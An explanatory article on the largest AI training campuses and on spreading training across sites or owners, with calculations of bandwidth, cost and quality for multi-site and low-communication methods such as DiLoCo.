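# Gigawatt AI Training Campuses and Geographically Dispersed Compute: Which Is Harder to Destroy, Seize or Govern?

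## What is a gigawatt training campus, and in what ways can training be spread out?

Companies train the largest artificial intelligence models on hundreds of thousands of specialized processors (AI chips) working together on one task. A training campus is a single site whose buildings house these chips and connect them with very fast local networks. The largest campuses draw a gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity or more. According to the research group Epoch AI, that is enough to power a mid-sized city such as San Diego. In the field, "compute" means the chips' processing capacity and, by extension, the chips themselves.

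A developer can train one model across several sites, and separate owners have pooled their machines over the internet to train smaller models together. Both practices raise the question of whether compute in many places withstands attack, confiscation and regulation better than compute in one place. The answer depends partly on how far apart chips can be while still exchanging the data that training requires.

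### How a model learns

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with the user's text to produce a reply. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The weights start out random, and the developer trains the model by repeating one step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the chips predict a large batch of text piece by piece and use their errors to compute the gradient, which is the direction to adjust each weight to reduce those errors. They then shift every weight slightly in that direction.

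One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers divide the work among many. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats data parallelism as the conceptually simplest way to do so. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, so each group computes a gradient from different text. If every group applied only its own gradient, the copies would become different models. The groups therefore combine their gradients over the network and make the same adjustment to every copy. This exchange is called synchronization, and in ordinary training it happens once per batch.

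Developers also split the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds only some of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, and passes intermediate results to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer, so chips must exchange partial results many times within every training step.

DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per weight, one full gradient takes up about 2.7 terabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if participants sent such gradients over home internet connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, each update would take 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. To finish the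 same run in 100 days, a developer has roughly 37 seconds for each update, including both calculation and data exchange. Local networks inside a campus are fast enough for this. Developers with slower links have to use methods that communicate much less, which usually reduces quality somewhat.

All this describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them against one another, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes more chip time than computing the adjustments, and the machines that generate them need little contact with each other. Epoch AI explains that these machines can keep working from weights two to five updates old while newer ones are in transit. In the INTELLECT-2 training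 run, which the startup Prime Intellect coordinated over the internet, the machines generating attempts supplied four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users. The weights stay fixed, so there are no gradients to exchange, and separate copies can serve different users from distant sites. Pretraining ties chips most tightly to one place, so arguments about whether training can spread out are mostly about pretraining. But Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a very large future run would go into reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data, both of which are easier to divide.

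### The largest campuses in December 2026

No public register of AI data centers exists, and owners disclose little. Epoch AI fills the gap with estimates from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It counts as one data center any group of buildings that stand near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, and that share a chip owner or an operator. At the end of November 2026 it tracked 99 of them. These were the five largest by power:

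| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

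IT power is the capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, so the whole Abilene site probably needs about a gigawatt too. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023 and 2024. To convert other chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This compares specifications, and real performance can differ.

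Ranking campuses by power gives a different order than ranking them by compute. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less compute, because its Amazon chips do less arithmetic per watt than Abilene's newer Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large site from a mid-sized one, but not to determine which site ranks second. The estimate for Colossus 2 can be checked against a filing by SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, to sell shares to the American public. The filing lists two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia processors each and at least 220,000 more processors in the next phase, using about 830 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates about 850 megawatts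 from the cooling equipment alone.

The same entry puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when its IT power was 946 megawatts. Epoch expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts early in 2027, at a total capital cost of $58.0 billion. New Carlisle had cost $39.3 billion by October and Abilene $31.2 billion by November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

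Campuses outside the United States are mostly much smaller. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs and excluded one zone of near-identical buildings, whose roofs had too few units to cool modern AI servers. In the remaining zones they looked for signs of use, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the colored ghost images that spinning fans leave in a photograph, and found them at three buildings. From Huawei's sales figures, and allowing four months for installation, they estimated that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to around three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older type.

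The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 was then about 14 times as large. Epoch has since raised that figure, and the ratio is now closer to 18. Most of the gap comes from size, as Horinger's operating buildings have 170 megawatts of IT power, about a seventh of what Colossus 2 has. The rest comes from less efficient hardware. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, against 0.84 at Colossus 2, or about two and a half times the power for the same nominal processing.

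### A large campus in a larger world

Even Colossus 2 holds a small part of the world's AI compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers each had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, under 2% of a world total of 15.7 million. That share was probably a little low, since Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle had about 470,000 by that month, which would be 3%.

Colossus 2 held just under 4% of the world's deployed AI compute in December 2026, according to a rough estimate that multiplies two shares. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the sites it tracks held 46% of that compute on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, and Colossus 2 accounts for 8% of the IT power at those sites. Epoch's interval implies a range of about 2 to 6% for Colossus 2. The estimate is rough because it mixes power with compute, and it is probably somewhat low because Colossus 2's chips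 are newer than most.

The largest site's share of the world's computing capacity seems to be rising slowly. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

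A single campus can hold a far larger share of one developer's compute than of the world's. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had around 500,000 H100-equivalents, while Anthropic, the company that uses it, had perhaps a million or somewhat more in total. Losing that campus would have removed about 3% of the world's compute and nearly half of Anthropic's. Neither figure measures how much any one training run would lose, since companies also use these sites for research and inference and can divide a campus among many jobs.

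### Parties, locations and jurisdictions

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many locations the compute is in.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| **Many parties** | No known example | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and other contributors) |

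xAI trained Grok 3 on chips in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, though it has not published the distances between them. Companies do this partly because it is hard to find enough power at a single site. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model with 10 billion weights, contributors on different continents lent machines and linked them over the internet.

Kryś and his co-authors put a question mark in the fourth cell. Colossus 2 comes close, since three companies use the site, but one company owns the chips and the three do not train a shared model. A true example would need several owners to install chips at one site and train a shared model on them. There is no technical obstacle to this, and it would be easier to engineer than INTELLECT-1.

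"Party" is ambiguous here because the company that directs a training run may not own the chips. OpenAI counts as one party in the grid because it alone directed the training of GPT-4.5. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A government that wanted to stop a training run there could go to either company. Oracle could hand over the machines, while OpenAI could hand over the know-how and the legal claim to the model.

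Writers use the terms for spread-out training inconsistently. "Distributed training" used to mean any training on more than one chip, which now describes every large model. Kryś and colleagues want to reserve "distributed" for many sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for a community without a central coordinator, but they note that many writers use the words interchangeably. Epoch AI, for instance, uses "decentralized" for a hypothetical company that links 23 of its own data centers by private fiber. Kryś and colleagues also acknowledge that no project has yet managed entirely without central coordination, so even INTELLECT-1, which is supposed to illustrate decentralised training, would not strictly meet their definition.

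From here on, multi-site training means one developer training one model across several sites, which it may own or rent. Multi-party training means many owners pooling machines over the internet to train one model, with or without a coordinator. Dispersal is the general term for spreading compute across more sites, more owners or more jurisdictions, so it has to be qualified each time.

The grid leaves out jurisdictions, which vary independently of sites and owners. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Georgia and Wisconsin are two sites with one owner under one national government. Stargate UAE, which Epoch expected to begin operating around December 2026, gives OpenAI another site, another chip owner (the Emirati company G42) and another government. A single project can also cross a border. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch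 suggests it may have done so because approval would come faster there.

The world's compute is much more dispersed by site than by owner or country. The largest site has about 4% of it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An attacker who has to target individual sites therefore faces a far more scattered target than a government that can act through the owners, at least if it is the American government.

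## Why do companies build giant campuses, and can one training run span several of them?

Chips that train one model together exchange data fastest when they are close together. Nearly all large runs use synchronous training, in which every chip waits for the others before starting the next step, so the cluster runs at the speed of its slowest part. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a run at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which one chip after another became slightly slower. The share of the chips' peak computing capacity used for training fell from 40% to 30% and recovered only after engineers removed the slow machines and restarted from a saved copy.

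### Why one campus is easier

A link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and latency (how long a signal takes to arrive) both matter here, and short cables help with both. At its Fairwater sites, Microsoft puts servers on two floors to shorten the cables between them, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025), and its chips exchange data at 800 gigabits per second. Google Cloud says that a data center network joining 134,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, can carry up to 47 petabits per second between its two halves (a petabit is a million gigabits). By comparison, MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic, carries 0.2 petabits per second.

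A single campus is also simpler to build and run. Epoch AI points out that long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress. Each additional site needs its own permits, workers and materials, and fiber that crosses state lines needs further permits. One campus can share a repair crew and a stock of spare machines, which is very useful because hardware fails often in large runs. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware failures several times an hour.

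Scattered sites also limit which training methods a developer can use. Any method that works over long links also works inside a campus, but some campus methods, such as tensor parallelism, need far too many exchanges per step to run between cities. If the next advance in AI needed much more communication, a developer with scattered sites could not use it at full scale. Epoch AI notes that current trends towards more reinforcement learning and artificial training data are instead reducing the need for communication.

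### Why one campus may not be enough

The main obstacle to a single campus is finding enough electricity. When Epoch AI searched American gas plants for spare capacity in 2025, the best location it found was the Rock Springs plant in Maryland, with about 800 megawatts. That plant runs only when demand peaks and generates 2% of what it could in a year. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily accommodate one gigawatt but five gigawatts would "take some work".

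A developer that finds enough power still has to connect to the grid. In October 2025, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more took over 55 months. The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and substations for a single customer that might go bankrupt, and they must handle swings in that customer's demand, which can reach hundreds of megawatts. Generators on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but at that time Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

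Several smaller sites in different grid regions avoid much of this. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers without new power plants if those centers cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

It is less certain how far power explains past multi-site runs. In slides on their paper, Kryś and colleagues list power constraints as the motive, but with a question mark. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of this size are outgrowing single data centers. That limit is unlikely to apply to whole campuses, because SpaceX's filing lists about 440,000 processors for Colossus 2, including its next phase.

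### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated whether a developer could spread a single 10-gigawatt pretraining run across much of the eastern United States. Ten gigawatts is about six times the IT power of Colossus 2. The calculation uses ordinary synchronous training, with data parallelism between the sites.

The sites would stand next to 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber would join them in a ring. The spare capacity totals almost exactly 10 gigawatts, which leaves no margin. In two pairs, the plants are about a kilometer apart or less, so the 23 sites would count as 21 data centers under Epoch AI's rule. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants would probably not be available and uses them to indicate how much power their regions could supply.

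Ten gigawatts would power 51,000 racks containing a total of 3.7 million Nvidia chips. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) in 100 days, roughly 100 times as much as the largest training run up to then. In Epoch AI's scenario, that compute is used to train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens.

How often the sites have to synchronize depends on the batch size. Each gradient is an estimate from a batch of text, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, though, more text barely improves the estimate, and the extra compute achieves very little. This limits how rarely the sites can communicate, because fewer updates require larger batches. Epoch AI relies on 2025 work by Bergsma and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows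 with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Extrapolated to 2,000 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.1 billion tokens per batch.

The time available for each batch follows from that:

time per batch = training time × batch size ÷ training tokens

A 100-day run that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, with 1.1 billion tokens per update, makes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows synchronization to take up to 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second.

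To synchronize, each site adds its own gradient to a running total and passes the total to its neighbor on the ring. Once every site has contributed, the finished sum travels back the same way. The developer cuts the gradient into 23 pieces that start at different sites, so all the links carry data at once. The exchange takes as long as a signal needs to cover the ring, plus the time it takes to push one full gradient through a link:

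synchronization time = signal delay + (weights × bits per weight) ÷ bandwidth

Light takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for 4,800 km. The switches at the 23 sites add less than one millisecond. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 petabits per second. The total delay is about 220 milliseconds per batch. Even if the chips sat idle during this delay, a 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer.

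### What the network costs, and what the result depends on

Burying the fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber itself about $6,700, so the ring would cost $290 million. Switches bring the total to $410 million. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion the buildings would cost, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

That total is probably too low, because Epoch AI does not price the optical transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. A link of 6 petabits per second has about 7,500 channels, so the ring would need about 345,000 of these modules. If each cost $10,000, an illustrative figure, they would add about $3.5 billion, and the network would cost about 4% as much as the buildings. That would still be under 2% of the cost of the whole project, so the conclusion still holds, but the "under 1%" estimate may be too low.

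Idle chips cost more than fiber. If $240 billion worth of buildings and hardware stands idle for 220 milliseconds in every 5 seconds, the developer loses the use of about $11 billion of it. The developer would therefore want to pay for faster links, or to send part of the gradient while the chips compute the rest, which Epoch AI expects to be possible. Location affects the project's cost more than either idle chips or fiber. In a survey of American markets that Epoch AI cites, construction costs ranged from $9.3 million per megawatt of IT capacity in San Antonio to $15 million in Reno, a difference of about $44 billion for this project.

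The critical batch size matters most to whether the scheme works at all. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the batch:

| Batch size (tokens) | Time per batch | Extra days on a 100-day run, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion (Epoch AI's figure) | 4.8 s | 5 |
| 730 million | 3.2 s | 7 |
| 250 million | 1.1 s | 20 |
| 63 million (as for DeepSeek v3) | 0.27 s | 81 |

In the last row, the plan would not work even with unlimited bandwidth, because the signal delay alone would take up 9% of the computing time. The first row rests on a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained on anything like 2,000 trillion tokens. The extrapolation is plausible, however, because the square-root rule, applied to DeepSeek v3's batches and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives batches of 730 million tokens for the larger run. Losing 7 days instead of 5 would not change a developer's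 decision.

Several other assumptions matter less, and some of them make the test harder than reality. The model is sparse, so only 4 trillion of its 72 trillion weights are used for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. The run is also all pretraining, which is the hardest case. Other choices make the test easier. Epoch AI assumes that engineers can already coordinate the chips within each site, and it does not estimate how often one of the 23 sites would fail and delay the rest.

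The problem nearly disappears for models of recent size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew of, has 2 trillion weights and was trained on over 30 trillion tokens. The square-root rule gives it a critical batch of about 135 million tokens, so a 100-day run would have nearly 40 seconds for each batch. A link of 0.1 petabits per second, a sixtieth of the bandwidth in the example, would carry the model's gradient in about a third of a second.

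Patel and colleagues had been more pessimistic in 2024. They calculated a round trip of 43 milliseconds between the American coasts and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. Its effect depends on how often the chips have to wait for it. The delay is negligible if they wait once per batch, since each batch takes several seconds of work, but waiting at every layer of the model would make training far too slow.

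### What companies have measured and what they have announced

Nvidia tested training across two sites in 2025. It trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips in Chicago, and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split cluster ran at over 96% of the speed of the single-site one, and used 49% of its chips' peak computing capacity, down from 51%.

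Nvidia kept tensor parallelism inside each site and used only data and pipeline parallelism between sites. It also combined the gradients in stages. The chips in each data center first added up their own gradients, leaving each chip with one piece of the sum. They then exchanged only these pieces with the other site and shared the result locally. The software sent the data in chunks while the chips kept computing.

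The measured round trip between the two sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for 1,000 km of fiber, because real cables take detours and pass through equipment. If the delay in the 10-gigawatt example also doubled, synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds and still meet the target. The test is weaker evidence about size, because it used two sites with 1,536 chips each, far short of 23 sites with 3.7 million chips. Nvidia has said its software could eventually join more than 500,000 chips, but that is a forecast.

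Google has trained its flagship models across data centers since 2023, and such runs were already routine there when other companies were planning theirs. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, describes training the largest one synchronously in several data centers, using data parallelism to join groups of up to 4,096 chips each. Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with groups of 8,960 newer chips. When some chips failed, the software dropped them and continued training on the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more.

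In the Gemini 2.5 run, 93.4% of machine time went into useful training. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls this share goodput and gives 97% for the first Gemini generation. That generation's largest model also spanned several data centers, so distance cannot explain the drop. Google attributes the lost time to hardware failures, and bigger clusters have more of them.

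Google's runs are nevertheless weak evidence about training over long distances, because Google has not published where the machines stood. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used about 40 megawatts and two to four neighboring buildings, perhaps on a single campus in Ohio. Google could spread a run over longer distances. Patel and colleagues described a group of its sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 24 km apart and a fourth 80 km away, with high-bandwidth fiber under construction between them. In 2026 Google Cloud announced that its newest network can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. This is a claim about capacity, and Google appears not to have published how it trained Gemini 4.

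Microsoft has built the most prominent long link. In November 2025 it connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft says it had laid over 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in a speech quoted in *Multicluster training* that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. That is a fifteenth of the capacity of each link in the 10-gigawatt example. If one link had the full 400 terabits per second to itself, it could carry the gradient of a model with 2 trillion weights in 80 milliseconds, which would be ample. The gradient of the 72-trillion-weight model would take almost 3 seconds per batch.

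In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company has published no speed or goodput for such a job. Its technical description gives at least as much weight to sending different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips. The fiber and the campuses exist, but a single pretraining run across them has so far only been announced.

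By 2026 smaller companies could buy this kind of link. insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Nvidia introduced Spectrum-XGS, network equipment for joining distant data centers, and claimed that it nearly doubles the speed of the software through which chips exchange data. A year later Nvidia's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* presented it as the standard choice for developers who outgrow one data center. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) describes a service from the American company WhiteFiber that makes two data centers 83 km apart appear to customers as one cluster. The service uses 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable that a customer rents without the operator's equipment. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by WhiteFiber's partner WEKA, gives the link's capacity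 as 136 terabits per second and its round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds, which is close to the physical minimum for 83 km. Neither figure measures training performance, but by the arithmetic above such a link would be fast enough to train a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth across both sites.

All these projects depend on dedicated fiber. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally, need much less bandwidth.

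### Have developers filled their sites before linking them?

Epoch AI predicted that companies would get as much power as they could at single sites and link sites only as a last resort. It expected linked clusters mainly for training runs above 10 gigawatts, with each site using between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

Developers still prefer large sites. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have both passed a gigawatt of IT power, and developers are still expanding single campuses. But the prediction that companies would fill one campus before connecting it to others has held up less well. When Microsoft connected Fairwater Wisconsin to Atlanta, the Wisconsin campus was far from full. By the middle of 2026 it had 369 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, about a sixth of the 2,263 planned for 2028. Together with Atlanta's 636 megawatts, that makes about a gigawatt, which is less than Colossus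 2 has alone. Google's first multi-site training run took place even before Microsoft connected its two campuses.

The most likely reason is that links are cheap. If a network costs one or two percent as much as the data centers it joins, a company can justify building it just to keep expensive chips busy, long before the company runs out of power. However, the forecast was about training runs, and for those it remains largely untested. No developer has published a frontier pretraining run that it spread across distant campuses because one campus was too small. GPT-4.5 may have been such a run, but the evidence is thin. An OpenAI paper on power, quoted in *Multicluster training*, mentions large jobs in several data centers "in the same grid", which could mean neighboring buildings or different states.

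If training runs do reach 10 gigawatts, they will probably use far fewer sites than the 23 in the example. Such a run needs about 7.7 gigawatts of IT power, which three or four campuses of the size planned for Wisconsin would supply. Using fewer sites requires fewer permits and links, and puts a quarter or more of the cluster at each site.

### What linking would do for China

A country with weaker chips needs more of them for the same work, and more power and space to run them. Linking sites would not remove that need. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 18 sites like Huawei's in Horinger, with a total of 3.1 gigawatts of IT power. The network could handle 18 sites, since the 10-gigawatt example has more.

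Slower chips reduce the demands on the links between campuses. Horinger's chips need about two and a half times the power for the same work, so a 10-gigawatt network of them would take about two and a half times as long to process each batch. The 220 milliseconds of synchronization would then equal 2% of the computing time, down from 5% with the faster chips. The full run would take 250 days.

Linking campuses would not give China more chips. If China still has the 10% of global compute that it has received since 2022, it has about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and a run on the scale of Colossus 2 would occupy two fifths of them. That estimate is rough, but only a large error would change the conclusion. China also has less need to spread training across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI notes that some Chinese high-voltage lines carry over 10 gigawatts, more than any American corridor,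 so a Chinese developer with enough chips could more easily power them all in one place.

Linking would therefore help China mainly to combine chips that are already in different cities, perhaps under different operators. That could matter to a government willing to interrupt other work for one very large run. It would not narrow the gap with the United States, where developers can also link their sites and have about seven times as much compute.

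## How can a model be trained over slow connections?

Sites without dedicated fiber can exchange far less data. Epoch AI's example training run, with a model the size of DeepSeek v3, would take about 5,000 years over home connections of 60 megabits per second. Participants can cut that time by exchanging updates less often, writing each number in an update with fewer bits, and leaving most of the numbers out. Together, these methods reduce the time to about four months.

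All of them change what the model learns, so they also reduce its quality. Researchers mostly measure this by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that, for models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, the loss falls in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights. Each model trained on 20 tokens of text per weight, so compute grew with N². On that curve, a method that raises the loss by 1% needs about 23% more compute to make up for it. This conversion is rough outside those experiments, but it helps in interpreting the percentages below.

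### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. It builds on federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many people's devices. Each participant, which can be a single computer or a whole data center, keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps before contacting the others. One round works like this:

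1. Participant m copies the shared weights θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own text. It ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. Researchers call the result the outer gradient, because the next steps use it as if it were a gradient.
3. The M participants average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
4. A second rule, the outer optimizer, changes the shared weights: v ← μv + Δ, and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv).

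Here v is a running record of earlier rounds, μ sets how long that record lasts, and η sets the size of the change. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the last step would average the copies. Typical settings are μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, which keep the model moving in directions on which successive rounds agree. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. In the first round, when v is still zero, the typical settings move the weight to about 0.91, somewhat further than the plain average of 0.93. Charles and colleagues note that the outer gradient is generally not the true gradient of any function, so the case for DiLoCo rests more on experiments than on theory.

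With 500 local steps per exchange, the example run needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. Each still takes 8 days, so the total falls to about 11 years.

DiLoCo's inventors found that 500 local steps reduced quality only slightly, but later tests have had mixed results. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight machines. They report a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.5 when the machines synchronized at every step, 18.7 with 100 local steps, 22.7 with 500 and 28.2 with 1,000. The loss was therefore 9% higher with 500 local steps than with synchronization at every step. By the conversion above, making up that difference would take about six times the compute.

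Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* Also with eight participants, going from 30 to 240 local steps raised the loss by 2%. Findings on model size also conflict. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long gaps better, while Koneputugodage and colleagues found that 1,000 local steps barely hurt a model with 160 million weights but clearly hurt larger ones.

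Tuning may be part of the explanation. Charles and colleagues found that the best η rises with the number of local steps, and they adjusted it each time. Horoi and colleagues also tuned their settings, but Koneputugodage and colleagues kept η at 0.7 throughout. Their run was also short, with only about 38 exchanges at 500 local steps, but Horoi and colleagues had even fewer exchanges at 240 local steps. So 500 local steps may be workable in a well-tuned run, though all of these tests used models far smaller than 671 billion weights.

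### Sending less in each exchange

Participants can also round the numbers they send, which researchers call quantization. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 32 cuts the amount of data by a factor of eight and shortens the example run from 11 years to 16 months.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, measured how compressing updates affects a model with 2 billion weights. Compared with 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised the loss by only 0.09%. Average scores on text tests hardly changed, but scores on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Quality collapsed below 4 bits, with the loss rising by 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit.

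The other way to shrink an update is sparsification, where each participant sends only some of the values, either the largest or a random selection. SparseLoCo, the method behind the Covenant-72B run, combines sparsification with DiLoCo. If the participants in the example send a quarter of the values, the 16 months fall to four.

A participant that threw the unsent values away would lose information for good. Horoi and colleagues tested two methods that do discard part of each update. Both did slightly worse than plain averaging even at the mildest setting, and the results got worse the more they discarded. Error feedback avoids the loss by carrying the remainder over to the next round:

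sent = compress(Δₘ + e), and then e ← Δₘ + e − sent

Here e is the part of the update that the participant has not yet sent to the others. If a weight's update is 0.3 and too small to send, the participant stores it. If the next update is 0.4, the sum of 0.7 may be large enough to send. Rounding errors accumulate and get corrected in the same way. The stored information arrives after the model has changed, and each participant has to store one more number per weight.

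Participants who send only the largest quarter of the values must also tell the recipients which weights those values belong to, which takes at least 0.8 bits per weight. The values themselves take 1 bit per weight on average (a quarter of 4 bits), so the data would shrink by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4, and the run would spend over seven months on communication. Participants don't need to send this information if the values are selected at random, because they can all derive the selection from the same random seed, but a random selection does not favor the values that matter most.

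| Method, each row adding to the one above | Data per update | Exchanges | Total time for exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.7 TB | 235,000 | 5,300 years (Epoch AI rounds to 5,000) |
| 500 local steps | 2.7 TB | 470 | 11 years |
| 4 bits per value | 336 GB | 470 | 16 months |
| A random quarter of the values | 84 GB | 470 | 4 months |

Nobody has measured the combined loss in quality at this scale. Epoch AI expects it to be modest and points to INTELLECT-1, which used 100 local steps and 8-bit updates. On Epoch's index of test results, INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period with similar compute. This is a single comparison, and the example run compresses its updates much more heavily than INTELLECT-1 did.

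### Computing while the data travel

In plain DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. INTELLECT-1's participants typically computed for 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7. In the example, if the calculation takes 100 days and the exchanges take 122, the run lasts 222 days. If the chips could keep working during the exchanges, the run would last about 122 days, or 100 with a connection of 73 megabits per second.

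Streaming DiLoCo, published in 2025, does this by splitting the weights into fragments and exchanging each one at a different time. Every fragment is still sent once per H steps, so the total volume stays the same, but the link no longer has to carry the whole model at once. Participants keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version a few steps later, when it is slightly out of date. Streaming DiLoCo's developers found that delays of up to five steps did negligible harm. A full exchange in the example takes about six hours, or some 500 steps, so staying within that limit would take roughly a hundred fragments.

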